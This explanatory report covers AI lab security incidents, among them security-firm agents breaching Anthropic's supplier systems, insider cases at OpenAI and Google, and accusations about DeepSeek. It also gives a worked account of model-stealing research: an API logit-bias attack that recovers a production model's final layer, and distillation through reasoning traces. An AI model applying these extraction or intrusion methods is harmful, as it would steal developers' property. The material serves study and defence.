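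Cathedral, a security start-up a few months old, announced that its AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) had entered Anthropic's business systems in October 2026, taking less than 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents got in through other companies' software for sales, personnel and IT. According to Cathedral's draft report, they reached salary details, job offers, meeting transcripts, and Slack messages in which staff discussed Anthropic's advanced models.

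Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited set of these systems but said it had not reached the weights, source code or customers' conversations. The company told the Washington Post that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). It also said that Cathedral had spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before giving up and turning to its suppliers' software.

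The two companies disagree about whether the test was proper. Chowdhary writes that it took place under a programme in which Anthropic invites outsiders to look for flaws, but the trade publication eSecurity Planet reported that Anthropic accused Cathedral of breaking the programme's rules. Cathedral said it had minimised its access to data. Each company has reasons to favour its own account. Cathedral sells security, investors value it at $1.4 billion, and at least three federal agencies have hired it, while Anthropic has to reassure its customers.

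An unnamed official in the Trump administration told the Post that if such a new company could do this, China might not be far behind. That warning is reasonable for business software but weaker for weights, which both companies say Cathedral did not reach. The Slack messages are more worrying because, as at OpenAI in 2023, the intruder found staff discussing their models on a system that was easier to enter than the ones that held the models.

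### The recording device at OpenAI

Also in October 2026, the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, over a recording device in a conference room that executives used. The Associated Press reported the main allegations in *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (ABC News, 2026). OpenAI found the device on 30 September, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. According to the criminal complaint, cameras elsewhere in the building had recorded Alfozan near the room about six times in September, although he wasn't authorized to use it. OpenAI then put a camera in the room, which the FBI says filmed him checking behind the television. OpenAI said it had used its own models to study the device and trace its origin.

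OpenAI dismissed Alfozan and said it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data. He pleaded not guilty on 6 November to one count of intercepting spoken conversations. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Wall Street Journal's report. Prosecutors have not charged him with stealing trade secrets or spying for a foreign state.

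They have suggested a foreign connection, though. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026), which relays a WIRED report, describes a court filing in which they alleged that a member of the Saudi royal family had been trying to recruit Alfozan for an AI project in Saudi Arabia. They also said the Saudi government had bought one-way tickets for his wife and baby, and that a member of the Saudi military had later booked them another flight. His lawyer replied that the member of the military was a relative by marriage and that Alfozan's wife had left because of a visa problem.

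Judge Alex Tse at first kept Alfozan in jail. He had doubts about a letter from the Saudi consulate offering to pay any bail he set, and compared it to a blank cheque. On 24 November, he changed his mind and approved release on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," he said, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The defence had told him that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft or of work for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors objected that this assumed their investigation was over, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). The trial is due to start in January 2027, according to 凤凰网's *交100万美元保释金，戴电子脚镣！OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获释* (2026).

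So far, the case concerns an alleged attempt to record conversations, with no known buyer. If the allegation is true, it fits RAND's concern about insiders. An employee of little more than a year was allegedly able to plant a device in a room he was not supposed to enter, and limits on how fast data leaves a server would not have affected what it picked up. Executives' conversations in such a room might include plans for research or future products, but not a file of weights.

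### Linwei Ding and Google's data centres

Prosecutors have gone much further in the case of Linwei Ding, a software engineer whom Google hired in 2019. A grand jury indicted him in March 2024 on four counts of stealing trade secrets, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. The department alleged that he had moved confidential files from Google's network to a personal account while secretly working with AI companies in China. The files described the design of Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together to train a large model, but did not contain any model weights.

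According to the indictment, Ding pasted material from Google's documents into the notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to his own account, which kept Google from noticing at once. He began in May 2022, and within weeks a Chinese start-up offered him a job as chief technology officer. By the following May he had founded his own company in China. Google grew suspicious only in December 2023, when he uploaded more files from China. It then learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of his company, and it found the earlier uploads by searching its logs. At one point a colleague had scanned Ding's badge at a Google building in the United States to make it look as if he were there.

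Prosecutors later widened the case to seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, and a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on all 14 in January 2026. Economic espionage carries up to 15 years in prison per count, compared with 10 for theft, and requires proof that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. Prosecutors relied partly on Ding's application to a government-backed talent programme in Shanghai, in which he wrote of helping China to build computing infrastructure that matched the international level. His lawyers argued that Google had not guarded the documents carefully enough for them to be trade secrets.

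A conviction after a trial is much stronger evidence than a company's complaint. Ding's conviction establishes that an employee of a leading AI developer took valuable technical secrets to benefit a competitor abroad, but not that the documents helped anyone train a better model. His company was young, and a description of how to run thousands of chips is of limited use without the chips.

### xAI, OpenAI and the market for researchers

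American developers accuse each other too. In August 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had worked on its Grok models and accepted a job at OpenAI. xAI said that Li had sold about $7 million of company stock, then copied confidential files to a personal device shortly before he resigned, and that he admitted the copying when confronted. In early September, Judge Rita Lin temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI.

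Later that month, xAI sued OpenAI itself, alleging that OpenAI had hired a series of xAI employees to obtain xAI's source code, training methods and knowledge of how to build data centres quickly. OpenAI denied wanting any other developer's secrets and called the suit part of a campaign of harassment by Musk. Musk had helped found OpenAI and was already suing it over its change from a non-profit.

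Lin dismissed xAI's complaint against OpenAI in February 2026 but allowed xAI to file a new version. She found that xAI had described what some of its former employees did as they left, but had not alleged facts showing that OpenAI encouraged them to take anything or that they used stolen secrets once they worked at OpenAI. The ruling concerned only what xAI alleged, so it did not decide whether Li or anyone else had taken files.

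Lin's ruling and Ding's conviction differ partly because of who stood to gain. Ding took documents and started a company in the same line of work, so prosecutors did not need to show that another employer had induced him to take them. When an engineer moves between two established companies, the new employer can truthfully say that it wanted the engineer and not the files. To prove otherwise, the company that lost the engineer needs evidence from inside its rival, which it does not have when it sues.

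Almost all agreements that forbid employees to join a competitor are unenforceable in California, so most researchers in San Francisco can leave one laboratory for another at once. They may not take documents or disclose trade secrets, but they may use their general skill and experience. The line between trade secrets and experience is hard to draw for someone who has spent two years learning which training methods fail. A wealthy company can get a good deal of a rival's knowledge legally by hiring the people who have it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though Meta disputed how he described the offers.

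In the week that it sued Li, xAI published the weights of Grok 2.5, its best model of the previous year, for anyone to download. It could give them away because it had better models by then. The knowledge it accused Li of taking was more sensitive because it would help in building the next ones. This is probably why disputes between American companies have mostly been about people and documents. A well-funded developer already has its own frontier model. A competitor's weights would be of some use to it, but running them would be very hard to explain if anyone found out.

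### Whether anyone has stolen closed frontier weights

No developer, court or government is known to have confirmed the theft of a closed frontier model's weights as of early December 2026. The leaks of LLaMA and Mistral's old model do not qualify, because Meta and Mistral had given out the files themselves and neither model was the best of its time. The closest known case to a confirmed theft of closed weights by hackers dates from October 2022, when intruders broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, a small company that sells story-writing and image-generation tools. Its private image models soon appeared online. Weights can therefore leave through a break-in, but the defences of a company as small as NovelAI are a poor guide to those of OpenAI or Google.

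How much comfort to take from the lack of a confirmed case depends on the kind of thief. Suppose that *p* is the chance, before considering the public evidence, that a theft has happened, and *q* is the chance that such a theft would have become public by now. If nothing has become public, the chance that a theft has happened is

$$P = \frac{p(1-q)}{1-pq}$$

The numerator is the chance that a theft happened and stayed secret. The denominator is the chance of hearing nothing, either because there was no theft or because it stayed secret. Suppose *p* starts at an arbitrary 30 per cent. For a thief who likes to show off, *q* might be 80 per cent, and hearing nothing lowers the chance of a theft to about 8 per cent. For an intelligence agency that keeps the weights to itself, *q* might be 10 per cent, and the chance falls only to about 28 per cent.

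The known cases suggest that *q* is high for leakers and low for careful thieves. Whoever leaked LLaMA and the Mistral model published the files. Cathedral announced its own intrusion, and someone who knew the forum group told Bloomberg about Mythos. Unlike these people, Ding was trying to keep a valuable secret, and Google took about 19 months to notice. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a developer may find nothing missing and must rely on logs and on somebody reading them.

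A developer that notices a breach may not disclose it. OpenAI said nothing publicly about the 2023 breach for more than a year, until the New York Times reported it. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers that sign it to report the theft of a model's weights to the EU's AI Office within five days, but doesn't ask them to make the theft public. Officials told RAND that governments, too, often keep quiet about the state operations they know of.

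Developers' statements need careful reading for the same reason. OpenAI's statement that it had "no indications" about Alfozan describes what its investigators had found by mid-October. Anthropic's denial that Cathedral reached the weights was firmer, and more believable because Cathedral did not claim to have reached them, despite a strong incentive to do so. But each statement covers only one incident and one suspect.

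Some indirect evidence suggests that no stolen model has reached commercial competitors. Users recognised the leaked Mistral model from its answers within days, so a company that sold access to a stolen model would risk discovery. Anthropic also accuses Chinese laboratories of running thousands of false accounts to collect Claude's answers, which they would have had much less reason to do if they already held its weights. An intelligence agency could still have a copy and use it only for its own work, which is the case RAND's highest security levels are meant to prevent.

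## Experiments in copying a model through its public interface

Researchers have tried two ways of copying a model from its answers alone. One is to calculate the weights, which works for simple models but has recovered only one layer of a large language model. The other is distillation, which trains a student model on the teacher model's answers. Its results range from a student that got worse to one that nearly matched its teacher. The experiments from before 2025 used models that are now obsolete and interfaces that providers have since changed, but they help explain why copyists came to want reasoning traces so badly.

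### Calculating the weights of simple models, 2016

Years before ChatGPT, companies such as Amazon and Google let customers train small prediction models online. Some services also let customers charge other people for their models' predictions. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) showed that a buyer of predictions could often work out the whole model.

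One common type, called logistic regression, might estimate the chance that a borrower will default from *d* facts about the borrower. It multiplies each fact *x* by a weight *w*, adds a constant β and squeezes the total into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+\beta)}}$$

The services reported *p* to many decimal places. Rearranging the formula gives

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w\cdot x+\beta$$

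so each answer supplies one linear equation in the unknown weights, and *d* + 1 answers are normally enough to solve for all of them. With a single fact, two queries will do. If the service returns 0.269 for *x* = 0, then β is −1. If it returns 0.731 for *x* = 1, then *w* + β is 1, so *w* must be 2.

The researchers trained models in their own accounts and then attacked them as an outsider would. Copying a model on Amazon that recognised handwritten digits took 650 queries and 70 seconds. Copying a decision tree on BigML, a smaller service, took 4,013 queries and about 35 minutes, and would have cost at most about $20 at BigML's prices. Both copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. When a service returned only the predicted label, without probabilities, the attack needed up to 100 times as many queries, but the copies still matched the originals on more than 99 per cent of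 inputs.

Large language models are much harder to solve in this way. They have billions of unknown weights, and the layers between the question and the answer are not linear, so the answers do not give a set of simple equations.

### One layer of OpenAI's models, 2024

The last step of a language model is linear, though, and *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed a way to exploit this. Most of the researchers worked at Google DeepMind, and one was at OpenAI.

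A language model condenses the text so far into a list of *h* numbers, where *h* is called the hidden width. It then multiplies this list by a final matrix of weights, *W*, to get a raw score for every word or word fragment it could write next. The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden width. Meta's LLaMA models, for example, had vocabularies of 32,000 and hidden widths between 4,096 and 8,192. All 32,000 scores therefore depend on a few thousand numbers, which leaves a pattern in the scores that an outsider can detect.

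Suppose a toy model has a vocabulary of four words and a hidden width of two. It condenses each prompt into two numbers, *a* and *b*, and then scores "cup" as *a*, "mug" as *b*, "shoe" as *a* + *b* and "hat" as *a* − *b*. The attacker knows none of this and sees only the scores:

| Prompt | cup | mug | shoe | hat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | −2 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
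| 4 | 1 | −2 | −1 | 3 |

The third row is twice the first plus the second, and the fourth is the first minus the second. However many prompts the attacker tries, each new row will be a mixture of the first two. The number of rows that are not mixtures of others is the rank of the table. Here it is two, which is the hidden width. In general, if *H* holds the condensed numbers for all the prompts, the table of scores (turned on its side) is

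$$Q = WH, \qquad \operatorname{rank}(Q) \le h$$

and the rank equals *h* once the attacker has tried enough varied prompts. For a model with a hidden width of 2,048, that means slightly more than 2,048 prompts.

Real scores contain rounding errors, so no row is an exact mixture of others. The researchers therefore measured how much each independent direction contributes to the table and looked for a sudden drop. They tested the method on six open-weight models whose hidden widths were already known, and in five cases the estimate was off by at most one. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they got 757 instead of 768 because the model uses only 757 of its 768 dimensions.

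The attacker can also use the same table to recover the final matrix, up to a change of coordinates. In the toy example, the first two rows could serve as the two columns of a matrix that reproduces every score the model can give. This matrix would differ from the original because the attacker cannot tell which two numbers the model uses internally.

No commercial API returned the full list of raw scores, so the attackers had to get them indirectly. OpenAI's API gave the logarithms of the probabilities of the five likeliest words, and it also let customers add a bias to the score of any word to make it more or less likely. The attackers added a large bias *B* to four unlikely words at once, which pushed them into the top five beside the model's usual favourite. If *y* is a reported logarithm and *z* is a raw score, then for any boosted word *i* and the favourite *R*

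$$z_i - z_R = y_i - y_R - B$$

Each query therefore revealed four scores relative to the favourite, and the attackers repeated this with other words until they had enough.

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tried the attack on five of its models. For ada, a small model with a hidden width of 1,024, finding the width cost about $1 and extracting the whole final layer cost $4. For the larger babbage, with a width of 2,048, the costs were $2 and $12. Finding the hidden width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which then powered the free version of ChatGPT, cost $200 for one version and $800 for another. The researchers estimated that extracting the final layers of these versions would cost $2,000 and $8,000, but did not do so. OpenAI confirmed that all the widths were right and asked the researchers not to publish those of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers deleted the data from the attack.

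OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Hiding the probabilities alone would not have been enough, because an attacker who can still set biases can adjust them until a given word barely becomes the model's first choice, which reveals that word's score. This takes about 3.7 queries per score, compared with a quarter of a query when the probabilities are visible.

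The final layer is a tiny part of a model. In the largest LLaMA, it has 32,000 × 8,192 weights, or about 262 million out of 65 billion (0.4 per cent). The researchers saw no obvious way to reach the layer before it, because the rank argument fails once the numbers have passed through a non-linear step. They also saw no immediate practical use for the layer they had, although its width is a clue to the model's total size. On this evidence, getting the exact weights of a frontier model still requires stealing the file.

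### ChatGPT's style without its knowledge, 2023

A competitor may not need the exact weights if a different model can do the same work. In March 2023, *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023), from a group at Stanford, seemed to show that such a model could be made very cheaply. The group started with 175 instructions written by people and had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 write 52,000 more, with answers, for less than $500. Fine-tuning the smallest LLaMA on this data took three hours and cost less than $100.

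Five of the authors then compared the two models' answers without knowing which was which. They preferred Alpaca 90 times and OpenAI's model 89 times. But many of the tasks were simple, such as writing emails and social media posts, and the group warned that the test was limited. Alpaca also seemed to invent facts more often than OpenAI's model, and wrongly named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania. The group restricted Alpaca to academic use, partly because OpenAI's terms prohibited using its models' outputs to develop competing models.

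Other imitations followed within weeks, and some people in the industry concluded that closed models would soon have no advantage. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues at Berkeley doubted it. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), they trained student models with between 1.5 billion and 13 billion weights on up to 150 million words and word fragments of imitation data. They got their general collection of ChatGPT's answers from the web, without using OpenAI's API, and it included about 50,000 conversations that users had posted on a site called ShareGPT.

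About 70 paid raters compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, again without knowing which was which. They judged about 70 per cent of the best student's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. In automatic tests, however, general imitation did not improve the students' scores on factual questions, programming or exam questions from many subjects, and it lowered some scores. On Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia, the 13-billion-weight LLaMA scored 20 before imitation training and 15 afterwards, while ChatGPT scored 31.

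The students had learned how ChatGPT writes. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the original LLaMA did so 13 per cent of the time, a trained student 81 per cent, and ChatGPT itself, asked a second time, 83 per cent. Training also raised the share of answers in an authoritative tone from 57 to 98 per cent. Raters who didn't know the subject mistook this confident, tidy style for knowledge. A model may therefore sound like ChatGPT or Claude, perhaps because it was trained on their answers, and still have very little of their ability.

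Imitation worked much better when it was narrow. The Berkeley group had ChatGPT write about 6,000 short factual questions and answers similar to those in Natural Questions. After training on these, the same LLaMA scored 27. Starting from a larger student model also helped far more than adding general data. The group concluded that most of a model's ability comes from its original training on huge amounts of text, and that cheap imitation could not make up for a weak base model. They also said that a company with an equally good base model could easily copy another model's manner and behaviour.

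### Reasoning from a thousand examples, 2025

By 2025, people trying to copy a model had better models to start from and a new kind of training data, the reasoning traces that a model writes as it works through a problem. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first well-known model to work through problems at length before answering. OpenAI hid o1's traces, but Google's API for an experimental Gemini model returned that model's traces.

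In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) used that API to collect traces for 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics. They discarded faulty material and any question that either of two Qwen models could already solve. They then chose 1,000 examples across 50 subject areas from the remainder and a few sets they trusted, favouring long traces. Fine-tuning a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion weights on these examples took 26 minutes on 16 chips.

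Before the training, this student solved eight of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, an exam for strong American secondary-school mathematicians. Afterwards it solved 15, while Gemini, its teacher, solved 18. The researchers raised the student's total to 17 by making it reason for longer when answering. Whenever it was about to stop, their software suppressed the stop signal and added the word "Wait", which often led the student to check its work.

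The model's scores seemed to rise steadily as it reasoned for longer, and the researchers presented this as a main result. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) disputes that interpretation. In its experiments, the pattern came mainly from cutting a model's reasoning short, which lowers its score, and it appeared whether or not the model had learned from a teacher's traces. The rise from eight to 15 problems is better evidence of what the student learned from the teacher, because it came from the training alone.

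The traces were useful even though only 53.6 per cent of them reached the right answer. Muennighoff and colleagues kept the wrong ones because they wanted the student to learn how to work through a problem. They found that the choice of examples mattered more than the quantity. A student trained on a thousand examples picked at random from the usable pool solved 11 problems, while one trained on the selected thousand solved 15. Training on all 59,000 raised the score only to 16 and used 394 hours of chip time instead of seven.

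These figures are hard to compare with those for the copying campaigns of 2026, which developers measure in exchanges. The thousand training examples came from about 59,000 exchanges with Gemini, so a copyist may collect many times more exchanges than it trains on.

A week after publishing the model, the group replaced Gemini's traces with traces from DeepSeek's R1 for the same 1,000 questions. The new student solved 17 of the 2024 problems without the "Wait" trick. It solved 15 problems on the 2025 exam, compared with eight for the earlier student. The group also tried traces from Claude 3.7 and reported, without giving figures, that these worked less well than R1's. The teacher's text clearly matters, even when the questions and the student stay the same.

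DeepSeek did much the same with its own model and far more data. It trained R1 mainly by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program could check. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that an early version's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during this training. DeepSeek then used R1 to produce about 800,000 examples, roughly three-quarters of them reasoning, and fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models with between 1.5 billion and 70 billion weights. The 32-billion-weight student scored 72.6 per cent on the exam, not far behind R1's 79.8.

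*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) describes how DeepSeek also compared copying with running the teacher's large-scale reinforcement learning directly on a 32-billion-weight model. DeepSeek reported a score of 47 per cent for the model trained this way. At this size, learning from a good teacher's answers worked better than using the teacher's training method. The conditions favoured copying, however, because DeepSeek owned the teacher, could see every reasoning trace and could choose the best ones. An outsider would often get only a summary of the reasoning, or none.

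### Why some students gain and others do not

One way to compare these experiments is to calculate how much of the gap between student and teacher the training closed:

$$G = \frac{\text{score after} - \text{score before}}{\text{teacher's score} - \text{score before}}$$

A value of 100 per cent would mean that the student caught up with its teacher. A negative value means that it got worse.

| Student and training data | Test | Before | After | Teacher | Gap closed |
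|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 13B, general ChatGPT answers | Natural Questions | 20 | 15 | 31 | −45% |
| LLaMA 13B, about 6,000 factual questions | Natural Questions | 20 | 27 | 31 | 64% |
| Qwen 32B, 1,000 Gemini traces | AIME 2024 | 26.7 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 70% |
| Qwen 32B, 1,000 R1 traces | AIME 2024 | 26.7 | 56.7 | 79.8 | 56% |
| Qwen 32B, 800,000 R1 examples | AIME 2024 | 26.7 | 72.6 | 79.8 | 86% |
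| Qwen 32B, 1,000 R1 traces | GPQA Diamond | 49.0 | 60.6 | 71.5 | 52% |
| Qwen 32B, 800,000 R1 examples | GPQA Diamond | 49.0 | 62.1 | 71.5 | 58% |

(GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 difficult science questions. DeepSeek's student started from a slightly different version of the Qwen model, so the "before" scores in its two rows are approximate.)

The student models of 2025 were much stronger to begin with. The Qwen model used for s1 could already solve 84 per cent of a standard set of 500 competition problems. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that its original training text contained a great deal of reasoning, and that their thousand examples only activated an existing ability. *DeepSeek-R1* similarly argues that models have substantial potential for reasoning before any such training. If so, the student already had part of the ability it seems to have taken from the teacher. But the teacher's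 contribution is not trivial, since R1's traces brought out more of that ability than Gemini's did.

The kind of data changed too. A typical ChatGPT conversation from 2023 contains an answer and perhaps a short explanation, while the traces of 2025 show long attempts at hard problems, including false starts and corrections. In Jiang's experiment, the student's mathematics score fell by more than half when the training data lacked the working, which suggests that this change made a large difference.

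How well copying works also depends on the skill being copied. An example that names the capital of Tanzania teaches one fact, and a student would need an enormous number of them to match ChatGPT's factual knowledge. A worked solution shows habits, such as checking a result or trying another method, that also help with new problems. The narrow success on Natural Questions is consistent with this, because six thousand questions could not have covered the facts in the test. The students probably learned to retrieve facts from their earlier training and give them in a few words. Gudibande and colleagues suggest that the general data did harm partly because its long, conversational answers were so unlike what the tests required.

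It is less clear how much more data helps. The table suggests that using 800 times as many examples raised the share of the gap the student closed on the 2024 AIME from 56 to 86 per cent. But Muennighoff and colleagues list DeepSeek's student at 72.6 per cent in one comparison and 58.3 in another, and at the lower figure the extra data made almost no difference. On the 2025 exam, the student trained on 1,000 traces scored 50.0 per cent and the one trained on 800,000 examples scored 49.6. Each exam has only 30 problems, so chance can shift a score by several problems. The first thousand well-chosen examples evidently help a lot, but on this evidence the next several hundred thousand might add a great deal or almost nothing, at least for competition mathematics.

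### Measurements from 2026

Earlier studies used different students, teachers and amounts of data, so nobody could tell whether one copying method was better than another or just had an easier task. To make the comparison fairer, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran six methods under matched conditions in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*. The teacher was a Llama model with 70 billion weights and the student was one with 8 billion. The simplest method trained the student directly on the teacher's answers. Other methods invented follow-up questions, compared the student's attempts with the teacher's answers, or trained another model to tell the two apart.

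Liu and colleagues measured capability, meaning how well the student does on new tasks, separately from fidelity, meaning how closely its behaviour matches the teacher's. The two can differ because a student may copy its teacher's mistakes or solve problems in its own way. They found that the ranking of the six methods depended on which measure they used. This fits the Berkeley result of 2023, in which students became much more like ChatGPT without becoming more capable. A developer that finds a rival's model behaving like its own therefore has only limited evidence of how much ability the rival gained.

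Most of these comparisons used 1,000 queries, and the largest used 10,000. That is a reasonable number for a university, but the largest copying campaigns involved millions of exchanges. Tests at this scale can show which methods work best with little data, but not how closely a well-funded company could copy a model.

Even a careful experiment may not measure how much the student gained. Jiang's student, for example, scored 67.8 per cent in mathematics after training. Alibaba had earlier reported that the same model, without this training, scored 75.5 per cent on the larger collection that Jiang's test problems come from. The comparison is rough because the test procedures differ, but the student may have gained nothing in mathematics from its teacher. Alibaba had already trained it expertly, and 10,000 ordinary answers from a somewhat larger model in the same family may have added little.

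Anthropic's own research findings are more worrying. In its September 2026 report on misuse, the company says that distillation "can deliver significant uplift" in using tools, programming, data analysis and logical reasoning, with fewer exchanges than the campaigns in the report had collected. It adds that a model distilled from a frontier model can help someone achieve dangerous capabilities in biology or hacking even if the exchanges contained little about either subject.

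Anthropic did not give scores, the number of exchanges or a description of the student model, so outsiders cannot check either statement. "Fewer exchanges" is also a very loose bound, since Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba alone. Anthropic has a commercial reason to present copying as both easy and dangerous.

Still, the published experiments make the first statement quite believable. Training on a thousand traces selected from 59,000 exchanges nearly doubled a student model's score on a hard exam, and every campaign for which Anthropic's February report gave a figure involved more than 59,000 exchanges. The claim that gains spread also has some support, since the students trained on R1's traces improved on science questions as well as mathematics, although their training data included some science. The evidence is much weaker for dangerous abilities in biology,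 because these depend on specialised facts as well as reasoning, and distillation has a poor record of transferring facts.

### What nobody has measured in public

The most informative experiment would be to train a model near the frontier twice, once with a rival model's answers and once without. No one has published one. A company accused of copying has the necessary data but also strong reasons not to publish it. Developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI could run a version with their own models, at considerable expense, and Anthropic may have done something similar on a smaller scale.

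Without it, the published results are an unreliable guide to what companies like Alibaba or Moonshot might gain. Their models are far more capable than a 32-billion-weight Qwen model from 2024, and the companies have large research teams of their own. A student already close to its teacher's level might gain little. But the 2025 results suggest that a strong student makes better use of good examples, so it might quickly learn whatever its teacher still does better. The experiments do not show which effect is larger.

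They also provide little evidence about the tasks that matter most commercially. Exam questions have short answers that are easy to mark, whereas the recent campaigns mainly sought examples of models writing software and using tools over long periods. This work takes hundreds of steps, and the model has to recover from its own mistakes. A student model trained on recordings of a skilled teacher model may rarely see the mistakes it will make itself.

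A student model that has never learned from another company's model is also hard to find, because developers train on web pages and chatbots' answers are now common there. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that some of the pages used to train its base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, though it says that DeepSeek did not add them on purpose. Such a model's score before an imitation experiment may already include some benefit from imitation.

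Finally, both s1 and DeepSeek's small models learned only by fine-tuning on examples. A frontier developer would normally continue with reinforcement learning, and might use a rival's traces mainly to give that stage a better start. The traces could then save months of work and reduce the number of chips needed, with little or no effect on the finished model's score. That score would not reflect these savings, even though they may be what matters most to a company trying to catch up.

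## DeepSeek R1 and the first accusations of copying, 2024 to 2025

Distillation mainly concerned engineers until January 2025, when DeepSeek released a reasoning model called R1. DeepSeek, which had grown out of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, was little known outside the industry. R1 came close to OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming, anyone could download its weights, and news reports put its cost at about $6 million. On 27 January, investors who had expected AI to need ever more chips sold technology shares, and companies tied to AI lost almost $1 trillion in market value. Within two days, a White House official and OpenAI had suggested that DeepSeek owed part of its success to OpenAI's models.

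### Microsoft's observation and OpenAI's suspicions

Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* (2025), citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reports that in the autumn of 2024, before R1's release, Microsoft's security researchers noticed people extracting a large amount of data through OpenAI's API. The researchers believed these people might have links to DeepSeek. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, told OpenAI. The sources said the activity might have broken OpenAI's terms of service or been a way round its limits on how much data a customer could obtain.

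On 28 January, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, told Fox News there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had "distilled knowledge out of OpenAI models", but he did not describe the evidence. OpenAI was more cautious, telling the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation, which it suspected was by DeepSeek, but giving no details. In response to Sacks's remarks, it said it was "reviewing indications" that DeepSeek "may have inappropriately distilled our models". DeepSeek and High-Flyer did not immediately respond to Bloomberg.

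Outsiders could check almost none of this, because nobody had published any account names, request counts or samples of the data. Even the people who had seen the traffic were unsure who was behind it. OpenAI also got little sympathy. 404 Media was among the first to object that OpenAI had itself trained on other people's work without asking or paying.

### Learning to reason without a teacher

DeepSeek had described its training method when it released R1, and a peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), appeared in Nature that September. The central part of the method does not need answers from another model. DeepSeek started from V3-Base, the base model for V3, its general-purpose model of December 2024. It gave V3-Base questions whose answers a program could check, including about 26,000 in mathematics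 and 17,000 from programming competitions.

The model attempted each question 16 times. A program compared the final answer with the correct one, or ran the code against a set of tests, and awarded one point for success and nothing for failure. (A second reward, for laying out the answer properly, is left aside here.) Training then compared each attempt's reward *r* with the rewards of the whole group:

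$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

If four of the 16 attempts succeed, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each successful attempt gets a value of +1.73 and each failed one gets −0.58. Training then makes the better attempts more probable, as it does when a teacher model grades them. Nobody shows the model a worked solution, so it has to find one itself.

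If all 16 attempts fail, they all have the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who refereed the Nature paper, explained in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that the method therefore needs a base model that already guesses fairly well. If each attempt has a chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of the 16 succeeds is

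$$1-(1-p)^{16}$$

This is about 81 per cent when *p* is 10 per cent, 15 per cent when *p* is 1 per cent, and under 2 per cent when *p* is 0.1 per cent. A base model that had learned useful patterns from another company's answers would have a head start, even if the reinforcement learning was entirely DeepSeek's own.

DeepSeek called the model it trained only in this way R1-Zero. Its final score on the 2024 AIME was within two points of the finished R1's, so nearly all of R1's ability on that test was present before DeepSeek added written examples. The later stages mainly improved how R1 answered users. On AlpacaEval, which uses a language model to judge which of two answers a user would prefer, R1-Zero scored 24.7 and R1 scored 87.6. If DeepSeek added ChatGPT's answers during these later stages, they probably improved R1's conversation more than its mathematics.

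DeepSeek released the weights of both models, so outsiders could test much of this. They could measure R1-Zero's scores but could not see how DeepSeek had trained it. Several laboratories tried the method themselves. DeepSeek ran a similar check on a small Qwen mathematics model from Alibaba. After reinforcement learning, the model scored 22.3 per cent on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9 per cent for Alibaba's fine-tuned version. Alibaba had released the model in August 2024, a month before o1 appeared, so it could not have learned to reason from o1, though its earlier training might have included text from older OpenAI models.

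### Where another company's answers could have entered

The largest possible source of OpenAI output in DeepSeek's models was the 14.8 trillion words and word fragments on which DeepSeek trained V3-Base. DeepSeek says this text came only from web pages and e-books, but admits that some of the pages contained OpenAI answers. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, V3-Base's knowledge ends in July 2024, before OpenAI released o1, so those answers could have come from GPT-4 but not from o1.

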